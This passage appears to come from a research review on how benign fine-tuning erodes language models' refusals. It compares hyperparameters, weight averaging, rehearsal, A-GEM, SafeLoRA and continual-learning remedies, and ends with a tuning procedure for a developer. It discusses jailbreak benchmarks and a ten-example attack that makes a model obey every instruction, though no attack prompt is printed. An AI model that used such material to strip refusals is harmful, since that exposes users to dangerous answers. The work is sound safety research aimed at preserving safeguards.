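Choosing settings by their ASR on AdvBench and then reporting ASR on the same prompts would make the tuned results look better than they should, because the lowest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose ten settings all had a true ASR of 8%, and the measured values had a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest would average about 5%. Such luck could account for a few points of Llama's 11-point drop on AdvBench, but not for drops as large as Qwen's 50 points or Phi's 31.

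Developers can reasonably choose settings by their safety scores, provided they use different prompts for the final test. But most developers choose by task performance, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues did, and that method doesn't select for the safest setting. The tuned results therefore show what developers can achieve if they measure safety during the search.

### How much of the loss remains on plain requests?

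The paper's tables don't include results for the models before fine-tuning, so the baseline has to come from other studies. Lyu and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.19% for the original Llama-2 on AdvBench. Relative to that baseline, default training raised ASR by 15.8 percentage points and tuned training raised it by 4.4, so about 28% of the safety loss remained with tuned settings.

The nearest baselines for the other two models come from Goel and colleagues. On HEx-PHI, they measured 8.72% for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.35% for Phi-3.5-mini, a later version of Phi-3. With those baselines, about 8% of the loss remained for Qwen and 35% for Phi. These estimates are rough because the prompts and the judge were different. If Qwen started near zero on AdvBench, 21% of its loss remained.

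The size of the improvement also depends on how harsh the default settings were. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, switching from default to tuned settings lowered its ASR on AdvBench from 18.46% to 8.08%, which is still above the 5.2% that Qi and colleagues measured at the officially recommended settings. The two studies may have used different keyword lists and system prompts, but on Alpaca the tuned settings appear to be no safer than the recommended ones.

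Llama's AdvBench results in the table also seem to come from keyword matching. Kim and colleagues write that a language model judged the answers on all the benchmarks in the table, but these results are identical to those they report elsewhere for keyword matching. That method counts an answer as safe if it contains any of about 35 phrases, including "illegal", "As an" and "Hello!", so it can easily miss a harmful answer.

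GPT-4o also scored Llama's answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The average fell from 1.594 to 1.338 on Dolly and from 1.634 to 1.340 on Alpaca. Measured as the distance above a perfect 1, harm fell by 43% and 46%, compared with 71% and 56% by keyword matching. Even if every answer that the keyword list flagged in the tuned Dolly model scored a 5, those answers would account for only 0.18 of the 0.338 above a perfect score. At least 0.15 must therefore come from answers that the list counted as safe. These could be many mildly harmful answers (15% of all answers scoring a 2) or fewer serious ones (4% scoring a 5).

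Keyword lists can also miss refusals from fine-tuned models. For this reason, *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), which also fine-tunes Qwen2.5-3B, uses a language-model judge instead. If Qwen's 63.46% also came from keyword matching, some of the answers counted as harmful may be refusals in Dolly's terse style.

AdvBench is also a fairly easy test to pass. After Alpaca training, Llama-2 gave harmful answers about three times as often to Qi and colleagues' own requests as to AdvBench's, though the two sets are equally direct. Kim and colleagues did not test their tuned models on Qi and colleagues' requests.

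For plain requests, careful settings can probably prevent more than half of the loss that a harsh default would cause, at least for small models trained on Dolly. They do not prevent all of it. Models tuned with careful settings still answered 5 to 18% of the AdvBench requests, while Llama-2 had answered almost none before fine-tuning.

### Disguised requests

The missing baselines matter more on WildJailbreak, because an aligned model may answer many disguised harmful requests even before fine-tuning. The paper's safest Llama model on this test was trained with a method that keeps the weights close to the originals, and it still answered 37.25% of the harmful prompts. The tuned settings prevented a little over 40% of the loss if the original Llama-2 answered about as many, and 15% if it answered none.

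The drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 2,000 harmful prompts, and at that size even Llama's drop of 8.65 points is more than five standard errors.

Part of the gain may come from models refusing more prompts in general. All three tuned models answered fewer of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If there were 210 of these prompts, as the percentages suggest, Llama answered 12 fewer, Qwen 18 fewer and Phi 11 fewer. Only Qwen's drop is larger than two standard errors, but the combined drop is almost three standard errors.

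One way to account for this is to subtract the percentage of harmful prompts a model answers from the percentage of harmless prompts it answers. A model that can't distinguish between them would answer both at the same rate and score zero.

| Model | Difference, default | Difference, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 points | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.5 points | 13.3 points |
| Phi-3 | 2.9 points | 12.0 points |

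After default training, Qwen and Phi answered disguised harmful requests almost as readily as harmless ones. Tuning the settings widened the gap between the two answer rates by 8 to 9 points for both models, or about two standard errors. Llama's 3-point improvement could be due to chance, so its benefit on disguised requests may only reflect general caution.

Careful settings protect only weakly against disguised requests. They prevented 9 to 16 harmful answers per hundred harmful prompts, but the tuned models still answered between half and two-thirds of the prompts.

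### Did the tuned models stay useful?

With tuned settings, Llama's MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 on Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 on Alpaca, but neither change means much. Elsewhere, the paper lists the Dolly model with default settings at the same ASR of 15.96% but with an MT-Bench score of 3.88 instead of 4.46. If this is one model scored twice, scoring alone can shift the result by 0.58, which is more than the change from tuning on either dataset.

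TruthfulQA scores rose in all three models. This could be a real advantage of gentler training, or the tuned models may have changed less from the originals and learned less from Dolly.

The same doubt applies to an experiment that tested an attack rather than benign fine-tuning, using ten examples written to make a model obey every instruction. The tuned settings lowered Llama's ASR on AdvBench from 45.77% to 0%, which is impressive only if the model learned the ten examples.

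### When the training data are refusals

If settings caused most of the damage, they should also control it when the data are meant to make a model safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B on such data. They used knowledge distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, answered 28,190 harmful prompts in ten languages, mostly by refusing. Training on harmful prompts isn't benign fine-tuning, but the purpose here was entirely protective.

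The researchers trained each student for two epochs with LoRA, at rank 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. They then tested it on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. Six of the languages, including Swahili and Javanese, were not in the training data. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). In a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe and human raters labelled 136 unsafe.

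| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe after, average of repeated runs | Unsafe after training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 19.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.6% | 4.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation made every student less safe. Their repeated runs support this for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. They report an average of 12.73% unsafe answers across Llama's four runs, but the four values they list average 12.37%, which is not an increase. Llama did give more invalid answers, and its share of safe answers fell from 77.3% to 73.4%.

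Qwen's rise in unsafe answers is also partly due to a gain in fluency. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. Afterwards, more made sense and more were unsafe. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese account for about 70% of the rise in Qwen's main run. Gemma's rise is much harder to explain this way because it was large in every group of languages.

The researchers then varied training from one to five epochs, which produced either similar rises in unsafe answers or more invalid answers. Full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ left Gemma at 19.8%, about the same as with LoRA. Varying the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ also produced no net improvement in safety.

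The learning-rate result is weaker evidence against Kim and colleagues than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues wanted the students to become safer than they had been, so a run at 10⁻⁵ that left a model as safe as before would count as a failure. Kim and colleagues claim only that careful settings reduce the loss. The distillation paper does not report unsafe rates for its lower learning rates, so the loss may have shrunk as Kim and colleagues predict.

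Changing the data had a clearer effect. A judge model classified 33.1% of the teacher's answers as "boundary" cases, which are technically safe but discuss the sensitive topic at length or otherwise resemble harmful text. When the researchers trained only on the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, and Gemma's loss of safety was less than half as large as with the full data. The simple refusals made up 57% of the data, so these runs also took fewer update steps. But the number of epochs had made little difference, so the content of the answers is more likely to be the reason. A developer who looked only at settings would have missed the boundary answers and left them in the data.

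### Newer and larger models

None of these newer studies repeats the comparison of default and tuned settings on ordinary harmless data. Kim and colleagues' claim therefore rests on results from four models with at most seven billion weights, though their search also included Llama-3.2-1B. They do not report how much the results vary between random seeds.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up involving four of the same researchers, used one set of LoRA settings throughout: rank 8, α = 4, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 5 and three epochs. Because the learning rate and α are so low, the first updates move the combined weights about a thirtieth as far as full fine-tuning at 2 × 10⁻⁵ would. The batch size is far from conservative, though, because it meant that three epochs on 5,000 examples took 3,000 steps.

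The safety loss was severe. After training on GSM8K, Llama-2-7B had an average attack success rate of 66.0% across AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and HEx-PHI. After training on programming problems, its rate was 46.4%. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B had higher rates after training on GSM8K, at 83.7% and 78.8%.

Alssum and colleagues started from base models rather than the makers' own chat models, and aligned them with 10,000 examples, half of them harmful prompts paired with refusals. When Lyu and colleagues trained Meta's chat version of Llama-2 on GSM8K, at twice the learning rate and for twice as many epochs, its ASR on DirectHarm4 reached only 11%. Differences in adapters, batch sizes and judges may explain some of that gap, but the comparison suggests that the original safety training can matter more than conservative settings during later fine-tuning. Such settings will probably help less when the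 starting model has had little safety training.

For properly aligned newer models, results at ordinary settings disagree. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B rise by less than two points after fine-tuning on GSM8K, so careful settings could have prevented little. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in the same model after standard LoRA training on the same dataset, and also in Gemma-2-2B. Aliev and colleagues found large losses on many other datasets, using a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ in every run. A lower rate might have prevented much of that damage, but they did not try one.

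The largest models with relevant results are the larger student models in the distillation study. Unsafe answers rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B, from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B and from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B, so size alone did not protect them. Zhang and colleagues don't report varying the settings for these models. It is also unknown whether the benefit of tuning the settings carries over to models with 30 or 70 billion weights.

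### Is some loss unavoidable?

Kim and colleagues reject an inherent trade-off, but their tuned models still lost some safety, so their results can't rule one out. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that some loss is built in. Under its assumptions, the harm to an existing skill such as refusing grows, early in fine-tuning, at least as fast as the fourth power of training time:

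loss of skill ≥ c · t⁴

Here c is a constant that depends on the model and the task. If the loss of safety behavior follows this curve closely, halving the training time cuts the loss to a sixteenth, and a very short or gentle run does almost no damage. Doubling the time multiplies the loss by 16, which would look like a sudden collapse. The trade-off would still be real, but it would be easy to avoid early in training if the model can learn its task before the curve gets steep.

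The Alpaca runs of Qi and colleagues do not seem to follow the steep part of that curve. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 should have an effect similar to training 2.5 times as long, which would multiply the loss of safety by about 39, but the harmfulness rate only doubled. The runs may already have been past the region where the theory applies, since it describes a smooth measure of skill near the start of training and the harmfulness rate can't exceed 100%. Runs at learning rates well below 2 × 10⁻⁵ would be a fairer test.

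Goel and colleagues also deny that the trade-off is fundamental, but they attribute it instead to ordinary training treating every example alike. Their method holds the model closer to the original on batches that look risky and lets it learn freely on the rest. Most of their evidence comes from harmful data. If they are right, a developer can preserve more safety behavior by changing what the training optimizes than by choosing a better learning rate.

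## What does a developer need besides conservative settings?

Most developers start from the settings their training service or software suggests. Those settings are meant to produce good results on the task, so a developer who also wants to keep the model's refusals has to do extra work.

### How developers choose settings now

Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service can set the batch size, number of epochs and learning rate multiplier, or leave any of them on "auto", according to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job*, the equivalent reference for its Azure cloud, gives "auto" as the default for all three. Because customers set a multiplier rather than the learning rate itself, they can't directly copy a value such as 2 × 10⁻⁵ from a safety paper.

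A sample job in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* shows what "auto" can mean. The developer uploads ten examples without choosing any settings, and the service trains for ten epochs at a batch size of 1, for a total of 100 update steps. Ten examples leave little room for a large batch, however.

OpenAI's advice on changing these settings is about answer quality. A smaller learning rate "may be useful to avoid overfitting", according to the OpenAI reference. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends one or two fewer epochs if the answers become less varied than expected, and a higher learning rate multiplier if training doesn't seem to converge. A developer who raises the multiplier moves toward the settings that did the most damage in the Alpaca runs.

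Developers who train open models usually choose the hyperparameters themselves. Predibase, which sells fine-tuning tools, recommends in *Hyperparameter best practices* starting LoRA at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with an effective batch size of 16 or 32, and lowering the rate if training becomes unstable. Aliev and colleagues used this learning rate and a batch size of 16, and their Llama-3-8B models ranged from almost fully safe to answering most harmful prompts, depending on the dataset, so following standard advice does not guarantee that a model stays safe.

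Some services also run their own safety checks. Microsoft screens the training data on Azure and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity level. It then tests the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. The second check matters more for benign fine-tuning, because the training data contain no harmful content for the first check to detect.

Customers have little control over such checks. In a forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer complained that OpenAI's tests had rejected a model trained with the same dataset, seed and settings that had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. This is only one complaint, but it illustrates that a pass depends on the provider's current test as well as on the model.

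OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027. Developers who then train open models on their own machines will have no provider testing the result.

### Task tests can't detect lost refusals

OpenAI tells developers to build tests before they fine-tune and to set aside part of their training data for testing. This is a good way to measure performance on the task. But if the training data are tutoring questions, the held-out data are too, and a model could do well on them even if it no longer refused any harmful requests.

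The same problem affects the choice of checkpoint, meaning a copy of the model saved during training. OpenAI's service saves one after each epoch and reports its loss and token accuracy on held-out data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the last checkpoint generally had the best task accuracy, so developers are most likely to deploy that one. By then, harmfulness had usually fallen again in their models but was still rising in Lyu and colleagues' Llama-2 models. A developer can't tell from accuracy whether harmfulness is rising or falling.

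Testing every checkpoint would show a loss of safety behavior, but OpenAI keeps only the last three. After a five-epoch job, a customer can't go back to the model from the first or second epoch.

### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no safety data. During training, they keep an exponential moving average of the weights, which starts at the original model. At each step t, they update it with the current weights θₜ:

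θ_avg,t = m · θ_avg,t−1 + (1 − m) · θₜ

The averaging weight m sets how much of the old average is kept at each step. The table compares the averaging method with the paper's other results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Rehearsal and A-GEM are two ways of using safety examples.

| Method | Safety data? | ASR, Dolly | MT-Bench, Dolly | ASR, Alpaca | MT-Bench, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | No | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
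| Tuned settings | No | 4.62% | 4.89 | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Moving average | No | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |
| Rehearsal | Yes | 4.81% | 4.30 | 9.81% | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.58% | 3.81 | 2.31% | 4.16 |

The moving average did better than tuned settings on both datasets, and it barely made the model more cautious. After training on Dolly, Llama-2 still answered 80.0% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 80.5% under default training. The method also worked for Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3 on plain requests, with attack success rates on AdvBench falling to 3.08% and 1.54%. But Qwen still answered 70.55% of disguised requests, more than the 66.70% it answered with tuned settings.

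The result depends heavily on m. On Dolly, an m of 0.01 gave an ASR of 10.19%, 0.25 gave 2.70% and 0.4 gave 0%, but at 0.4 the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29. The paper is also inconsistent about the value it used, giving 0.1 in its description of the experiments but listing the 2.70% under 0.25 in its comparison of values.

The formula itself is more puzzling. With m = 0.25, three-quarters of the average comes from the current weights, and less than 0.1% comes from weights five or more steps old. One epoch on Dolly takes over 900 steps at a batch size of 16, so the original weights would almost disappear from the average early in training. The averaged model would then be nearly identical to the ordinary fine-tuned one and should be about as harmful.

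The actual method probably differs from the printed formula. If training continued from the average after each step, it would have roughly the same effect as lowering the learning rate by 25%, which seems too small a change to explain the result. If each step moved the model a quarter of the way back to its original weights, the model could never get more than about three full-sized steps away from them. That would easily protect refusals, but the model could learn little. A developer who wants to use the method should find out which version produced the results and check the loss on held-out examples of the task.

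The software needs little extra storage. It has to keep a second copy of the trained weights, which takes about 14 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights in a 16-bit format, and far less if the developer trains only an adapter.

### Adding safety examples

Rehearsal means mixing examples of harmful requests and refusals into the training data, so that the model keeps training on refusals while it learns the new task. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, rehearsal left about as many harmful answers as tuned settings did. They don't report a run that combined the two, although a developer could easily do both.

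Qi and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 500 safety examples to Alpaca lowered the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 19.7%. The original model's rate was 5.5%, so the safety examples prevented a little under half of the increase.

This result may be modest partly because 500 examples are only about 1% of Alpaca. Alssum and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety data equal to at most 5% of the task data was enough to maintain safe behavior, while larger shares could make a model refuse harmless requests. For Alpaca, 5% would be about 2,500 examples.

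The content of the safety examples also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' distillation experiments, models trained only on simple refusals ended up safer than models also trained on long answers about the dangerous topic, so using such answers for rehearsal is risky.

A-GEM, short for averaged gradient episodic memory, uses safety examples to correct the updates. At each step, it computes one gradient on the task data and another on stored safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part from the task gradient:

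g_task ← g_task − (⟨g_task, g_safe⟩ / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe

A small step along the corrected gradient should not raise the loss on the stored examples. This correction gave the lowest ASR in the table on both datasets, but some of the gain in safety was just a greater readiness to refuse. After training on Dolly, Llama-2 answered only 67.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, nearly 13 points less than with default training. Its MT-Bench scores also fell.

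### Correcting an adapter after training

SafeLoRA, a 2024 method, modifies a finished LoRA adapter without safety data or further training. For each adapted matrix, it subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's and treats the difference as the part of weight space that holds safety. It then projects the adapter's change onto that part. If the similarity between the projected change and the original falls below a set threshold, SafeLoRA replaces the original with the projection.

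The method takes little compute, but the developer needs the weights of both the base and the aligned model. That rules out commercial models and any open model whose maker released only the chat version.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA, using each method's checkpoint with the best task accuracy. Each cell gives the LoRA result, then the SafeLoRA result, for the two tasks with full written solutions. Llama Guard judged the answers.

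| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K harmful answers | Science10k accuracy | Science10k harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.8% → 32.7% | 11.2% → 7.2% | 55.4% → 47.4% | 10.8% → 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% → 67.8% | 6.9% → 3.2% | 74.1% → 69.9% | 3.6% → 6.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 72.8% → 79.1% | 8.5% → 6.9% | 75.3% → 76.8% | 14.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 76.8% → 81.6% | 7.0% → 5.9% | 77.7% → 75.9% | 5.7% → 9.7% |

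SafeLoRA reduced harmful answers in six of the eight cases and increased them in the other two, both with 8B models trained on Science10k. Both increases are more than four standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain them, though different seeds might give different results. Task accuracy fell in every case for the Llama models, by as much as 8 points, but rose in three of four cases for the Qwen models.

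SafeLoRA also helped with the single-letter answers that safety judges have trouble scoring. For Qwen-3-4B trained on ARC, the harmful rate fell from 48.7% to 5.8%, while accuracy fell by only one point. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that the method partly prevents the loss of coherence on ARC and BoolQ, so some of the drop in the harmful rate may only reflect the model's ability to write sentences again.

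Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest harmful answers can sacrifice most of what the model gained from fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it lowered the harmful rate from 3.2% to 2.5%, a drop of about 13 answers out of 1,840, but it also lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 49.7%, barely above the original model's 45.9%. A developer who selects for safety alone can easily end up with a model that has hardly learned its task.

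### Methods from continual learning

Rehearsal and A-GEM come from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another without losing earlier skills. Alssum and colleagues tested six methods from this field, treating refusal as the earlier skill. Every run in the table started from the Llama-2-7B model they had aligned themselves, and the ASR is again an average over three sets of harmful prompts.

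| Method | Uses safety examples? | ASR, GSM8K | Problems solved, GSM8K | ASR, code | Problems solved, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | Yes | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | Yes | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | No | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
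| Elastic weight consolidation | No | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | No | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

The researchers favor dark experience replay. Before fine-tuning, it runs the aligned model on a set of harmful prompts and stores its logits z, the raw scores the model gives to each possible next token. During fine-tuning, it penalizes the model for giving different scores:

loss = task loss + λ · average of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

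Here x is a stored prompt, f_θ(x) is the current model's logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary rehearsal trains the model only on which words to write, while this method also preserves how likely each word was under the original model.

Learning without forgetting uses a similar penalty but needs no safety examples. It runs the current and original models on the developer's own harmless prompts and penalizes differences between the two models' last hidden states, the internal features from which a model computes its next token. This reduced the ASR on GSM8K from 66.0% to 2.7%.

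Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights, with a larger penalty for weights that mattered more for refusals. It prevented less than half of the safety loss on GSM8K, and on code it reduced task performance by more than half. Kim and colleagues' plain l2 penalty on weight changes also did little. Together with the success of learning without forgetting, these results suggest that limiting changes in what the model computes is more effective than limiting changes in its weights. However, poorly chosen penalty strengths could also explain the failures.

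One reservation about the low attack success rates is that the replayed safety examples resembled the data originally used to align the model. A developer who starts from Meta's chat model doesn't have Meta's alignment data and has to use a public substitute, as Kim and colleagues did. The loss in task performance is also uncertain. The researchers used only 500 GSM8K problems, so the fall from 24.8% to 22.0% is about one standard error.

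A developer who uses replay should also check for over-refusal. The paper reports it only for runs where 10% of the training data were harmful. In those runs on GSM8K, the model refused 14.4% of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts with dark experience replay, 3.0% with learning without forgetting, and 1.3% after ordinary training. The rates may be different when all the training data are harmless.

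Training also takes longer with every method that uses safety examples, because each step has to process those examples as well as the task data.

### Is advice on settings worth giving?

The case for conservative settings is strong because they are easy to adopt. A developer can lower the learning rate or enlarge the batch in any training software, without collecting safety data or obtaining a base model. Training may take longer, but nothing else has to change. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on Dolly, these changes worked about as well as rehearsal.

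However, conservative settings take almost no extra work only when a developer follows a fixed recommendation. Kim and colleagues say that a search like the one behind their tuned results can be "prohibitively expensive", and they offer the moving average as an alternative that needs less compute. The best values from one search may not work elsewhere, since the right learning rate varies with the model, the dataset and the type of adapter.

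Conservative settings also don't guarantee that a model is safe. A developer who has used a low learning rate knows that the risk is probably lower than with a higher one, but not whether the model still refuses what it refused before. The same is true of the other remedies. Each has its own setting, such as m, λ or SafeLoRA's threshold, and SafeLoRA made two of the eight models in the table more harmful. Whichever remedy a developer chooses, the finished model still needs a safety test.

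### A procedure for one developer

Suppose a developer wants to turn Llama-3.1-8B into a mathematics tutor, using LoRA and the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. The original model solves 45.9% of the test problems, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues reached 68.5% with LoRA. The developer sets a target of 65% before training starts.

The developer then tests the original model on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that sound suspicious, such as the 250 safe ones in XSTest, to get a baseline for later comparisons. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, the original model gave harmful answers to 5.1% of harmful prompts, so the developer might set a limit of 7%. The right limit depends on who will use the tutor, and schoolchildren may need a stricter one.

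The developer next runs a sweep over four learning rates, such as 2 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, keeping the effective batch size at 64 and the LoRA rank and α fixed. Each run lasts five epochs, with a checkpoint saved after every epoch. The developer discards any checkpoint that scores below 65% on held-out problems, no matter how safe it is. If the lowest learning rate never reaches 65%, the developer either trains for more epochs at that rate or rules it out.

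The remaining checkpoints all perform the task well enough, so the developer now tests their safety on a set of harmful prompts and picks the two safest combinations of learning rate and number of epochs. Because the first scores partly reflect luck, the developer then trains each combination with four more seeds and tests all ten models on a second set of harmful prompts.

A developer also needs to check each of these models for coherence and over-refusal. Measuring perplexity and reading a hundred answers by hand will expose incoherence, such as a model that replies to every prompt with an equation. Running the XSTest prompts will show whether a model has become safer only by refusing more.

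This requires 12 training runs, which would take about a day on two workstation graphics cards at the speed Kim and colleagues report for Dolly, if mathematics problems take as long to process as Dolly's examples. Many companies could afford that, though perhaps a student could not. A smaller version would compare only two learning rates and use three seeds for the better one.

If the average harmful rate is below the limit and results are fairly similar across seeds, the developer can deploy the model whose scores are closest to the average. Picking the safest of the five seeds would again favor a model that scored well by chance.

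If the rate is still above the limit, the developer adds safety data. Five percent of the training set is about 370 examples. Some should pair harmful requests with short, plain refusals. Others should pair harmless requests that sound suspicious with helpful answers, to discourage over-refusal. Alssum and colleagues included both kinds when they aligned their models. The developer then retrains at the chosen learning rate with several seeds and repeats all the tests, including the mathematics test.

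If that isn't enough, the developer could try learning without forgetting or dark experience replay next, although both require changes to the training code. The developer could also start from a different aligned model, or place a classifier such as Llama Guard in front of the tutor to block harmful requests. A classifier protects users even if the model no longer refuses harmful requests, but it also makes mistakes and needs testing.

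The results hold only for the model and dataset tested. When either changes, the developer has to repeat the tests and probably the sweep. Sometimes the provider forces the change. OpenAI, for example, will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano on October 23, 2026, and recommends GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement. Settings that preserved refusals in the old model may not do so in the new one.
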